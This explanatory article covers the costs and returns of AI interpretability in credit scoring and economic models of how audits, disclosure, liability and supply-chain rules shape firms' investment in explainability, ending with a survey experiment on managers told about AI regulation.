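# Why organisations invest in AI interpretability, and what regulatory enforcement changes

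## What interpretability costs an organisation and what it is for

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how an AI model works internally. Organisations that build or use AI have to decide how much interpretability to pay for. Credit scoring is a clear example, because lenders have used statistical models since the 1940s and the law often requires them to explain the results.

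Suppose a lender needs a new model to predict which applicants will default. It could use a scorecard, which sorts each item in a credit record into bands, gives each band a number of points and adds them up. Or it could use gradient-boosted decision trees, which are hundreds of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, show that a scorecard gives an applicant who uses 85 per cent of the available credit the same number of points for it, whether the rest of the file is fifteen years old and spotless or two years old with recent arrears. Boosted trees can let the meaning of that 85 per cent depend on the rest of the record. But they have no "scorecard-style coefficient table to give a regulator", according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked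 populations* (2026).

A US lender that refuses credit must also give the applicant an adverse action notice, which states the specific reasons or informs the applicant of the right to obtain them. Under Regulation B, a federal rule, those reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a scorecard can read them from the points, while one that uses boosted trees adds an explanation layer, a second program that divides the applicant's shortfall among the factors.

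That division depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 per cent of the available revolving credit. They compared this applicant with two groups, keeping the model and the applicant's record the same. The delinquency contributed most to the gap when the group was a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. Revolving credit use contributed most when the group was passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, who used 27 per cent of their credit on average.

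### How much accuracy is at stake

The usual measure of a credit model is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guesswork scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares models on six large loan datasets. With defaults at 15 per cent of loans, the boosted-tree program CatBoost scored 0.770 and logistic regression, the method behind the conventional scorecard, scored 0.716. When the researchers removed defaulters until only 0.25 per cent of loans were bad, CatBoost scored 0.683 and logistic regression 0.689. CatBoost also overstated the default rate by 1.27 percentage points on average across 14 datasets, while logistic regression was almost exact. A lender that uses the model to decide how much capital to set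 aside may care more about this error than about ranking.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, denies that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and simplicity in noisy problems such as predicting who will repay a loan. Because nobody can make these predictions perfectly, many different models have about the same error rate, and some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac and tried to improve on a single scorecard by adding complexity, but gained nothing. The original scorecard, which Hoadley came to call the "Fat Scorecard", also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. The argument does not extend to recognising images or processing language, where the right answer is rarely in doubt and, as Rudin grants, very complex networks dominate.

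These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Baesens and colleagues used plain logistic regression as their readable model, and Rudin considers that too simple for many problems. Rudin's simple models include generalised additive models, which learn a separate curve for each input and add the curves up. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six models over 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine, a descendant of generalised additive models, had the best average rank, at 2.75 against 2.80 for LightGBM, which also uses boosted trees. On the 24 real-world datasets, LightGBM was narrowly ahead, with an AUC of 0.9094 against 0.9080.

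As a compromise, a lender can keep the boosted trees but constrain them so that, for example, a higher debt burden never lowers the predicted risk. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, tested such constraints on five public datasets and found that they typically reduced AUC by less than 0.2 per cent on large datasets and by around 2 to 3 per cent on small ones with many constraints. There are still too many trees to read, but the direction of each constrained input's effect is predictable.

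A lender may lose several AUC points of accuracy or almost none, depending on which readable model it has the staff to build.

### Understanding a model and explaining its decisions

Explainability is the ability to give understandable reasons for a particular output. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, distinguishes it from interpretability. Explainability concerns why a model recommended accepting a particular application, while interpretability concerns how it arrived at that recommendation. A model can have more or less of either. Usage varies, and the US standards agency NIST defines the two words the opposite way round.

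An inherently interpretable model is simple enough to read directly, like a scorecard or a small decision tree. Lenders have long valued these compact forms because, according to *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), sorting characteristics into bands helps people understand and review a model. For larger models, an organisation can use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the model's output after training.

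- SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, crediting each with its average contribution over the different orders in which the inputs could enter the calculation. An insurer might use it to inform a customer that driving history had 40 per cent of the influence on a premium, vehicle type 30 per cent and location 20 per cent.
- LIME makes slightly altered copies of one case, runs them through the model and fits a much simpler model to the results. The simpler model indicates which inputs mattered most in that case.
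- A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome. A refused applicant might learn that the bank would have lent at an income of £45,000, where the actual income was £30,000.

All three can mislead. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) describe an explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model never used it, and a lender that runs approximate SHAP twice with different random seeds and gets two different sets of important factors. The first error would be a problem under Regulation B, which requires the stated reasons to match what the lender actually scored.

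Mechanistic interpretability is research into what the internal parts of a neural network compute. A basic decision tree does not need this research. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) classes it as highly interpretable in the mechanistic sense because a reader can trace every decision from root to leaf. A large language model has billions of parameters and no comparable path for a reader to trace.

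Legal and supervisory requirements differ in whether they call for explainability or interpretability. An adverse action notice calls for explainability, because the applicant needs the true reasons for the decision and has no use for the model's internals. Model risk management, a bank's procedures for testing, documenting and challenging the models it relies on, comes closer to interpretability, because the guidance calls for independent staff to judge whether a model is conceptually sound.

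### The costs

Interpretability adds to development time. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, draws on case studies in finance, healthcare, telecommunications and other sectors. It reports that teams that left interpretability until late in a project often faced costly retrofitting. In a regulated industry, retrofitting can also delay release, because a change to a live system can require extensive validation and approval. The work also requires an unusual mix of skills (machine learning, interface design, business knowledge and regulatory compliance), and organisations struggle to hire or train people who have it.

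The cost of computing explanations can be trivial or ruinous. Martens and colleagues imagine a card company that explains every transaction, including the ones it did not flag, at one cent each. At 100 million transactions a day, it would spend $1 million daily on explanations that customers do not want. These figures are invented, but costs also differed with scale among the practitioners in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026). One with a small operation reported no major costs, while another with a large operation had to watch every call to the model.

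A model that needs no explanation layer can use less computation. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine scored 88,413 survey respondents in 0.1 seconds. A large pretrained model took 1,153.8 seconds of graphics-processor time and was no more accurate.

Finally, interpretability can expose information that an organisation wants to keep private, sometimes for commercial reasons. A counterfactual can reveal a bank's income threshold, and a detailed account of why a payment looked fraudulent helps future fraudsters. Other reasons for secrecy are less respectable. Ramachandram and colleagues warn that some people in an organisation may resist interpretable systems for fear that transparency will reveal errors and biases in existing processes. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that discards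 every explanation mentioning gender to hide that its model uses it, a motive that a bigger budget would not remove.

### The returns

Debugging is the first benefit of interpretability that a model's builder sees. In 2007, Rudin began working on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, but power engineers could understand the logistic regression model. Their comments helped the team find faults in the data and refine the problem, which led to a more accurate result overall.

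Trust is a less certain benefit of interpretability. In a thought experiment, Ramachandram and colleagues suppose that most people would hesitate over a diagnostic tool that errs 2 per cent of the time without explanation, even when the alternative is a doctor who errs 15 per cent of the time but can explain every decision. However, an explanation can also put people off. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit officer who receives 20 SHAP values, cannot make sense of them and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending.

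Organisations comply with the law partly to avoid penalties and partly to get through examinations with less effort. Banks apply closer scrutiny to models they rate as riskier, and complexity raises the rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that the guidance makes explainability matter most for the models that lack it. A lender that uses an opaque model therefore pays repeatedly for testing and review.

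Interpretability is also meant to improve safety by helping organisations catch a model's faulty reasoning before it does harm. An insurer that cannot see how its model sets prices may underprice a risk for years without noticing.

Not every system brings these returns. Ramachandram and colleagues accept that low-stakes applications may need no interpretability, so low spending is sometimes good judgement. Where the stakes are high, timing discourages investment, because the work takes money from this year's budget and time from the current project, while many of the returns come later. Some of the returns also go to other people, such as the applicant who receives a true reason for a refusal.

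### Four facts about a rule

A legal duty can change that calculation, but "regulation" covers four separate conditions: a rule exists, its meaning is clear, someone checks whether organisations follow it, and organisations that break it are punished. Each of the first three can be true without the next.

Besides Regulation B, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires firms to provide meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties for high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring and hiring.

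Ramachandram and colleagues observe that few regulations define a "sufficient" explanation and most do not specify how to evaluate one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidance on model risk from authorities in five countries and found that only a couple of the documents mention explainability explicitly. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says that a model bought from an outside supplier is not fit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that validation may have to rely on the best available information, so a bank has to guess how much is enough.

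Supervision is a regulator's continuing examination of a firm, which banks undergo whether or not they face penalties. An audit is a check of an AI system or its operator, by a regulator or by a third party that the operator hires. A hired auditor has an incentive to keep the operator as a client. Punishment may be a fine or a defeat in court. Enforcement is what an authority does to secure compliance with a rule, including inspections, audits, orders, fines and lawsuits.

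A vague rule under close supervision may change a bank's behaviour more than a precise rule that nobody checks. But supervision has limits too if it checks only whether the bank followed the rule's wording. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports experiments in which developers often wrote explanations that complied with the wording of a policy but did little to help the people meant to read them.

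### The claim that interpretability is a luxury

Ramachandram and colleagues write that organisations with tight budgets or aggressive timelines may view interpretability "as a luxury rather than a ...", particularly when legal requirements are unclear or loosely enforced. They base this claim on practical experience with companies and did not measure it.

Scarcity may reduce investment in interpretability, and it may do so most where the law is weak. The second claim implies that firmer enforcement should make the greatest difference to organisations with the fewest resources. It could be false even if the first is true, because a firm with no money and no specialists might respond to a strict rule by abandoning its AI system or producing paperwork rather than investing in interpretability. Fear of exposure also makes the claims harder to test, because an organisation that is hiding something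 and one that is merely poor may both spend nothing, and they look the same from outside.

Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions about cause and effect. An economic model shows what follows if firms behave as its equations assume, but not whether they do. An experiment that randomly assigns people to read about a regulation can isolate the effect of reading about it, but it often measures their intentions rather than their employer's later spending. Surveys show how common a practice or complaint is. Interviews provide reasons, but only those that a small number of people remember and are willing to admit. Checks of actual compliance record what firms did, but without a comparison group they cannot show what the rule caused. Enforcement records contain only the cases an authority chose to pursue, so they omit firms that complied for fear of a fine. Some AI laboratories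 invest without being required to, which shows that investment can happen without a rule, but not how much a rule would add.

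## Economic models of firms that choose how explainable to be

A firm that expects an inspection can find and fix the faults in its AI system, but it can also make them harder for the inspector to find. Lambin and Raizonville (2022) model a firm with both options in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*. A later version appeared in the journal *Information Economics and Policy* in December 2025 as *From Black Box to Glass Box*.

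In the economic model, explainability is the extent to which a firm's managers or a regulator can identify misconduct by an algorithm. This is wider than the usual meaning and overlaps with interpretability, because a manager might spot misconduct either by reading a simple algorithm or by applying SHAP to an opaque one. The model uses no data on real firms' spending.

### The firm's decision

The firm uses an algorithm that earns a fixed revenue but may also do something harmful, such as keeping prices artificially high, perhaps without the firm's knowledge. The firm chooses two numbers between 0 and 1. One is x, the explainability of the algorithm. The other is p, the probability that the algorithm does nothing wrong. The firm wants to make this total as small as possible:

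C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) · m · η(x) · F

- C(x) is the cost of moving explainability away from x₀, the level the firm would choose without regulation. It includes lost accuracy and developers' time. Moving in either direction costs something, so obscuring an algorithm is not free.
- Ψ(x, p) is the cost of compliance, such as internal audits. It rises faster and faster as p increases. Explainability lowers it, because people find faults more easily in a system they understand, and also lowers the cost of each further improvement in compliance.
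- The last term is the expected fine. The firm pays the fine F only if the algorithm misbehaves (probability 1 − p), the regulator audits the firm (probability m) and the audit detects the misconduct (probability η(x)).

The regulator chooses m, the audit frequency, to minimise a total of its own:

(1 − m · η(x)) · (1 − p) · K + γ(m)

K is the harm misconduct does to society, so the first part is the expected harm from misconduct that no audit catches. γ(m) is the cost of auditing. In the basic version, the regulator cannot observe x beforehand and audits all firms equally often. The firm and the regulator each anticipate the other's choice correctly.

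At the firm's best choice of p, a slightly higher probability of compliance costs exactly as much as it saves in expected fines:

Ψₚ = m · η(x) · F

The same reasoning for x gives a second condition:

C′(x) = −Ψₓ − (1 − p) · m · F · η′(x)

The left side is the cost of a little more explainability. The term −Ψₓ is the resulting saving on compliance, and the last term is the resulting increase in the expected fine, since η′(x) measures how much a more explainable algorithm helps the auditor. The regulator adds audits until the next one costs as much as the harm it would prevent: γ′(m) = (1 − p) · η(x) · K.

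### When audits make algorithms more opaque

Suppose that explainability does not help the auditor, perhaps because the auditor tests only the algorithm's outputs. Then η′(x) is zero and the last term of the second condition disappears. The remaining term on the right, the saving on compliance, is positive, so the firm raises x above x₀. Audits therefore always increase investment in this case, because fines give the firm a reason to comply and explainability lowers the cost of doing so.

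If explainability helps the auditor a great deal, the increase in the expected fine can outweigh the saving on compliance, and the firm then sets x below x₀. Lambin and Raizonville call this obfuscation. It is a form of strategic opacity, in which a firm keeps its system hard to understand because understanding it would help an enforcer. The firm can have this incentive without knowing of any actual violation, as long as there might be one that an auditor could find.

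Economists had studied concealment before, mostly in environmental regulation. Lambin and Raizonville cite 1994 work by Anthony Heyes in which frequent inspections encouraged firms to hide things and thorough inspections encouraged them to be open. In that literature, concealment only hindered inspectors. An opaque algorithm also hinders the firm that runs it, which is why the outcome can go either way.

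The effect of audits on explainability depends heavily on how good the auditor already is at detecting misconduct. Lambin and Raizonville work out one case with specific cost functions, a harm of 1 and a fine of 4. In that case, audits increase explainability only if η′(x), the auditor's gain from explainability, is smaller than the cube of the detection rate at x₀. The limit is 0.73 for an auditor who already catches 90 per cent of misconduct and 0.125 for one who catches half. For one who catches 20 per cent, it is only 0.008, so almost any gain to the auditor from explainability will push the firm towards opacity.

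In the extreme case, where an auditor can detect nothing at x₀, the auditor has no reason to audit and the firm has no reason to comply or invest. Lambin and Raizonville thought in 2022 that most machine-learning systems fit this case. They suggest a legal minimum for explainability in such cases, but concede that regulators would first have to define and measure explainability.

### A worked example

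The following numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from either version of the paper. The example keeps the audit frequency fixed to isolate the firm's decision.

Let C = 10(x − 0.3)², so the firm starts at an explainability of 0.3. Let Ψ = 2(1 − 0.5x)p², and let m · F = 4, for example a one-in-five chance of an audit and a fine of 20. Without audits, the firm gains nothing from compliance, so it chooses p = 0 and stays at x = 0.3.

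First, take an auditor who detects half of all misconduct whatever the firm does, so η = 0.5. The two conditions become:

4(1 − 0.5x)p = 2

20(x − 0.3) = p²

The solution is x ≈ 0.32 and p ≈ 0.59. The firm complies more than half the time and invests slightly more in explainability.

Next, take an auditor whose detection rate is η = x + 0.2. At the firm's starting point this auditor also detects half of all misconduct, but the firm can now change that. The conditions become:

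4(1 − 0.5x)p = 4(x + 0.2)

20(x − 0.3) = p² − 4(1 − p)

Explainability falls to about 0.20 and compliance to about 0.44. The table also shows two cases with the same second auditor but a different fine.

| Situation | Explainability (x) | Compliance (p) | Detection rate (η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0.30 | 0 | none |
| Detection fixed at 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Detection rises with explainability | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
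| As above, half the fine | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| As above, double the fine | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Doubling the fine reverses the result. The firm now complies fully. With no misconduct to hide, it loses nothing by helping the auditor, and explainability still makes compliance cheaper. Of the three fines, the middle one produces the most opaque algorithm.

Lambin and Raizonville write that audits can be counterproductive where firms obfuscate, and that governments should then consider leaving firms alone. In the third row of the example, audits make the algorithm more opaque, but they also raise compliance from 0 to 0.44. Audits cannot lower compliance in the basic model, because an unaudited firm does not comply at all. So the case for leaving firms alone has to depend on the cost of audits and obfuscation, or on the view that explainability is valuable in itself.

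### What public disclosure adds

A law could require firms to reveal how explainable their algorithms are. The regulator would then see x before deciding how often to audit each firm, and the firm would choose x knowing this. The firm's condition gains a new term, m′(x), which is the change in audit frequency that follows from a little more explainability:

C′(x) = −Ψₓ − (1 − p) · F · (η′(x) · m + η(x) · m′(x))

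If m′(x) is negative, more explainable firms face fewer audits. This signalling effect arises because the regulator knows that compliance is cheaper for a firm that understands its algorithm, and so expects such a firm to comply. The prospect of fewer audits gives firms an extra reason to invest in explainability. When explainability does not help the auditor, signalling is the only effect, and disclosure always increases both explainability and compliance.

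If m′(x) is positive, more explainable firms face more audits. A regulator that wants its audits to succeed may concentrate on the firms whose algorithms it can understand, which Lambin and Raizonville call regulatory opportunism. Firms foresee this and invest less, so disclosure reduces both explainability and compliance. This is most likely when fines are small and explainability helps the auditor a lot but does little to make compliance cheaper. With the paper's specific cost functions, however, disclosure helps whenever the firm would comply more than half the time.

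As a remedy, Lambin and Raizonville propose a credible commitment by the regulator, for example through a law that removes ease of detection from its objectives.

These firms provide less explainability than would be best for society. A planner who counted everyone's costs would use almost the same condition as the firm in the basic model, but would add the term for the auditor's improved detection instead of subtracting it, and would multiply that term by the harm K instead of the fine F. The gap between the firm's interest and society's is therefore largest where explainability would most improve an auditor's detection.

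### When explanations are part of the product

*Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models a policymaker, two competing firms and their customers. The model does not include misconduct or audits. Customers value explanations of individual decisions as a feature of the product. For example, one lender might explain to an applicant how six of the eight items on the application affected the score, while another might explain only two.

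The policymaker moves first and sets a level of explanation, ξ, between 0 (none) and 1 (full). If explanation is optional, each firm then decides whether to offer that level or nothing. If it is mandatory, both must offer it. The firms next choose the quality of their products, then their prices, and finally each customer buys from one of them. A customer's benefit from a product depends on:

θ · quality − price − t · (1 − ξ) · distance

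θ is how much that customer cares about quality. The distance is the mismatch between the kind of explanation the firm offers and the kind that suits the customer, and t is how much a mismatch matters. Two lenders that use different explanation methods, such as SHAP and LIME, suit different customers.

As ξ approaches 1, the mismatch term shrinks to zero, because a full explanation suits everybody. The firms then have one less thing to distinguish them, so they compete harder on price and their profits fall. If profits turn negative, the firms leave the market and customers get neither product nor explanation. When both firms use the same method, a very high requirement can leave no stable outcome. In a Carnegie Mellon University press release, Malik adds that customers might prefer less than full explanation because it can lead to better products.

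The title of *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, by Mohammadi and colleagues, overstates the paper's case against regulation. They find that a mandate set at the best level gives society at least as much total benefit as optional explanation does. A mandate adds nothing when customers care little about explanations, and requiring full explanations can do harm. The two versions of the paper differ on whether to leave the market unregulated. In the 2022 version, a simplified model with fixed choices of price and quality suggested that an unregulated market might do better than a regulated one. In the version published in *Marketing Science* in 2025, the policymaker maximises consumer surplus instead of total welfare, and flexible rules do better than either full transparency or no regulation.

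The harmful result depends on treating explanation as a matter of taste over which firms compete. That may fit a personalised shopping service, but it fits lending less well, because a refused applicant who needs to know whether the lender broke the law is not choosing between styles of explanation. The model also assumes that every customer buys from one of the firms, so it leaves out people whom both lenders refuse.

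In this model, the lower-quality firm never gains by being the only one to offer explanations, while the higher-quality firm sometimes does. Explanations cost nothing in the model, so a small budget cannot be the reason. This bears on the claim that interpretability is a luxury, since a firm with a weak product may neglect explanations simply because they would not win it enough customers.

### When a rule covers only part of the supply chain

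Many organisations adapt an AI model that somebody else built. A government then has to decide whether to regulate the original developer, the firm that adapts the model, or both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this choice in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. They model safety as a single quantity and do not discuss explainability.

The regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety for the AI developer, the specialist that builds on its model, or both. The developer then invests in the model's performance and safety. The specialist, such as a firm that adapts the model for hospitals, makes a further investment and sells the product. The two companies share the revenue, but if either walks away, both get nothing.

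In one numerical example, a developer and another company equally split the revenue from a product, which equals its performance plus its safety. Each company's costs are the squares of its contributions to performance and safety. Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.5. The developer receives half the revenue from safety, 0.25, and spends 0.0625 on its contribution, which leaves 0.1875.

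Suppose the regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.4, a level the product already exceeds. The developer can then contribute no safety, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The product reaches exactly 0.4, so it is less safe than it was without the rule. The developer is better off, because it receives 0.2 and spends nothing. The same happens for any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind reduces safety whenever costs are quadratic and the market alone would lead both companies to invest in both performance and safety.

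Stronger rules on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles, and each company's net return from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies would have liked to make this bargain without a regulator, but neither could trust the other to keep it, and a rule that binds both removes the need for that trust.

The backfiring result depends on the developer moving first and on the specialist being able to make up any shortfall by spending more. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that their equations leave out the fact that adapting a model sometimes makes it less safe, and that competition among specialists could change the results.

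They also suggest that other attributes with a similar structure might behave in the same way. Explainability could be one of them. If only lenders have a duty to explain refusals, a company that sells credit models has less reason to make them readable, because its customers can add an explanation layer. But the comparison is imperfect because a lender that cannot see inside a purchased model may be unable to make it interpretable at any price, and a strict rule might lead it to stop using the model.

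### Lower liability for developers who invest

A government could also reward explainability directly. *Legal Liability for Unavoidable AI Harm Should Depend on Explainability* (2025) uses a game-theoretic model to propose that developers should face less liability for unavoidable harms, such as those from hallucinations, if they can demonstrate more explainability. Courts would compare the developer's practices with industry benchmarks to decide whether the harm was unavoidable or came from a design flaw. In Lambin and Raizonville's terms, the lower liability rewards x itself, which could offset the firm's fear of helping an auditor. But courts would then need to measure x, which is also the obstacle to a legal minimum. Industry-led benchmarks would also give developers influence over the test that decides their own liability.

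Explainability can also affect who pays when an AI system causes harm. In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) compare a medical AI "Oracle", which gives no reasons, with an "AI Colleague", which explains its reasoning. They argue that explainability is crucial to dividing responsibility between the manufacturer and the doctor or hospital, and that it may reduce defensive medicine, in which doctors make choices to protect themselves from lawsuits.

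Liability can also discourage the investigation that explainability makes possible. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that developers of the most advanced AI have reason not to look for harms they may have caused, or to disclose them, because what they find could help someone sue. This resembles strategic opacity, with a plaintiff in place of the auditor. The problem is especially serious for the most advanced AI because society relies on the same developers to discover its risks. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers who fail to investigate or to hire independent evaluators, but doubts that any liability rule can remove the incentive, and therefore calls for regulation that requires developers to investigate risks before harm occurs. A discount for explainability would address part of this problem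 if it covered what the developer learned as well as what tools it had.

### How realistic the assumptions are

In their models, Lambin and Raizonville assume that the most accurate algorithms are often the hardest to explain, while Mohammadi and colleagues, citing Rudin, assume no trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The credit studies support neither assumption as a general rule.

Lambin and Raizonville's main result does not depend on the trade-off. C(x) also includes developers' time, and obfuscation can occur for any reasonable shape of that cost. Lowering the cost of changing explainability does not necessarily prevent obfuscation either, because it makes it easier for the firm to move in whichever direction it already prefers. If the 10 in the worked example becomes a 5, so that changing x costs half as much, the firm facing the first auditor raises its explainability to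 0.34 instead of 0.32. The firm facing the second auditor drops to zero, and its compliance falls to 0.20. A real cost curve may be lopsided, however. If readable models were just as accurate and deliberate obscurity were still expensive, opacity would be less attractive.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, offer evidence on the trade-off from a large set of US credit records. In their model, a regulator sets limits and a lender then chooses a scoring model within them. The regulator can insist on a simple model that it can read completely, or allow a complex one and check a simplified description of it. They built a credit score with boosted trees, trained on over 200,000 borrowers with more than 500 features. Without constraints, the lender would have been 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority ones. A general-purpose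 description of the model's average behaviour let the regulator reduce that gap to 0.9 points. A description focused on the variables most related to group differences let it reduce the gap almost to zero.

Restricting the lender to a simple linear regression worked less well, reducing the gap by only 1.0 point and making the predictions considerably less accurate. A more flexible model that is still readable, such as an explainable boosting machine, might have done much better.

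The more important lesson from Blattner and colleagues is that a regulator can improve the detection rate by choosing better tools, whereas Lambin and Raizonville treat that rate as a fixed function of the firm's choice. If an auditor detects more misconduct even in opaque systems, the firm has less to gain from opacity. However, the regulator must know what it is looking for, and a targeted description could miss a problem that nobody had anticipated.

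Another assumption is that the regulator must prove misconduct. Lambin and Raizonville note that firms would have much stronger reasons to invest if they had to prove their innocence instead. Some bank supervision comes close to this. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank's failure to understand a purchased model counts against it even if nobody has found a violation. Strategic opacity is a more plausible concern in lawsuits over discrimination or price-fixing, where the authority has to build the case. Lambin and Raizonville's model also rules out fines for innocent firms. If auditors sometimes made false accusations, an honest firm would have another reason to keep an algorithm it could explain.

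Fines are also limited by what a firm owns. Ramakrishnan makes this point about catastrophic harms, but it applies to any firm whose assets are smaller than the penalty. In the worked example, halving the fine almost halved compliance, and doubling it ended obfuscation. A fine large enough to produce full compliance may be impossible to collect from a small firm. That weakens the idea that firmer enforcement does most for organisations with the fewest resources. None of these models uses data on real fines or detection rates.

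A further assumption is that one quantity, x, serves both the firm and the auditor. In practice, a firm might build good internal tools and show the regulator something less useful. Its compliance costs would then fall without a higher risk of detection, and outsiders could not see its investment. Disclosure rules would have to cover the internal tools to change this.

All the models also assume that firms want information that helps them make better decisions. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested this with people who acted as loan officers and used an AI system's predictions of default to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the system penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants became more likely to override its profit-maximising advice. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants sought the predictions and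 avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations appeared purely financial or when Chan hid the borrowers' demographic details.

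## An experiment on managers who were told about AI regulation

Economic models predict that audits can raise or lower a firm's investment in explainability. In August 2019, four researchers tested how real managers respond to regulation. They gave US managers a short text about AI, chose at random whether it described a regulation, and then asked about their plans. The working paper, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), reports the detailed results. The journal version, by the same four researchers, is *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared online in 2022.

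The researchers recruited people through SurveyMonkey's online panel and received 2,610 responses. They dropped anyone who was not a manager, worked at a business with fewer than 50 employees, said they had not paid full attention, or finished implausibly fast. That left 1,245 managers, of whom 42.5 per cent worked in healthcare and pharmaceuticals, 38.9 per cent in retail and wholesale, and 18.6 per cent in automotive and transport. They spent about seven minutes on the survey on average.

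### What each group read

Everyone read the same opening paragraph about companies that had already benefited from AI. The second paragraph differed between five groups of roughly equal size.

- The control group read that executives need to think about business strategy, the transparency and "explainability" of algorithms, bias, safety and privacy. The text did not mention regulation.
- The general regulation group read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress. It would make firms disclose how they design and train AI systems, and report the systems' effects on safety, fairness and privacy to a government agency.
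- The agency group read about the regulator of their own industry. Healthcare managers learned that the Food and Drug Administration planned to approve AI products before sale and to assess how firms manage risks, including those related to explainability. Retail managers learned that the Federal Trade Commission would probably require firms to assess and disclose the effects of their AI. Automotive managers learned that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wanted to remove barriers to self-driving vehicles and preferred voluntary guidance.
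- The existing law group read that the law on negligence, employment and civil rights already applies to AI, and that firms could face liability.
- The privacy group read about the California Consumer Privacy Act, which makes firms disclose how they use and store personal data.

None of the texts stated the probability of an inspection or the size of a fine. The control text also makes a positive effect on explainability harder to detect, because it told managers to think about explainability, while the texts on general regulation, existing law and privacy did not mention it by name.

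### Concern about transparency and plans to adopt AI

The managers then said how many business processes they would use AI in during the following year, from none to ten or more. They also rated the importance of five ethical issues, including "transparency and explainability", and divided a hypothetical AI budget among six categories. The table shows how each group differed from the control group, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. An interval that includes zero means the data are compatible with no effect.

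| Text | Processes using AI | Budget share for AI strategy (percentage points) | Budget share for training (percentage points) | Importance of transparency (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General regulation | −0.55 (−1.06 to −0.04) | +3.0 (0.6 to 5.4) | −2.3 (−5.0 to 0.3) | +0.04 (−0.12 to 0.21) |
| Industry's own agency | −0.39 (−0.87 to 0.10) | +2.2 (−0.1 to 4.6) | −1.5 (−3.8 to 0.8) | +0.22 (0.02 to 0.41) |
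| Existing law | −0.62 (−1.10 to −0.14) | +2.7 (0.0 to 5.5) | −2.0 (−4.6 to 0.6) | +0.16 (−0.03 to 0.34) |
| Data privacy | −0.44 (−0.83 to −0.06) | +0.4 (−2.0 to 2.8) | −1.7 (−3.7 to 0.3) | +0.16 (−0.05 to 0.36) |

All four texts raised the average importance managers gave to transparency, but only the agency text did so clearly. Its effect would move a manager from the middle of the control group to about the 59th percentile. Every text clearly raised concern about safety, by 0.19 to 0.30 standard deviations. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* suggests that managers find safety easier to assess and quantify than transparency or bias.

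Managers planned to use AI in 3.4 processes on average. The general regulation text reduced that number by about 16 per cent, and the existing law text by about 18 per cent. The existing law text came closest to a threat of enforcement, because it warned managers about liability their firms already faced.

Lee and colleagues conclude that regulation by an industry's own agency discourages adoption less than general regulation does. The evidence for this is weak, because the agency text's effect is not clearly different from either zero or the general text's effect, and the ranges for the two texts overlap almost entirely. The Brookings summary states more simply that all four texts reduced the intention to adopt AI.

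### Where the planned money went

If a company divided a $100,000 AI budget as the average manager in the sample did, it would put $22,400 into research and development, $18,800 into hiring people to run AI systems, $16,400 into training current employees, $15,000 into software from outside vendors, $14,600 into AI strategy, and $12,900 into computing and data.

Managers who read about general AI regulation would spend about $3,000 more on strategy and $2,200 more on hiring. They would take about $2,300 of this from training, $1,700 from software, and $1,200 from computing and data. Spending on research and development would hardly change. Lee and colleagues interpret the shift as regulation making firms "think" while doing less to build their employees' skills.

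The evidence that managers planned to spend more on strategy is stronger than the evidence about what they planned to cut. Planned spending on training and on software fell in all four groups, but each of those eight estimates is compatible with no change. The six shares had to add up to 100 per cent, so a larger share for strategy meant a smaller share for at least one other category.

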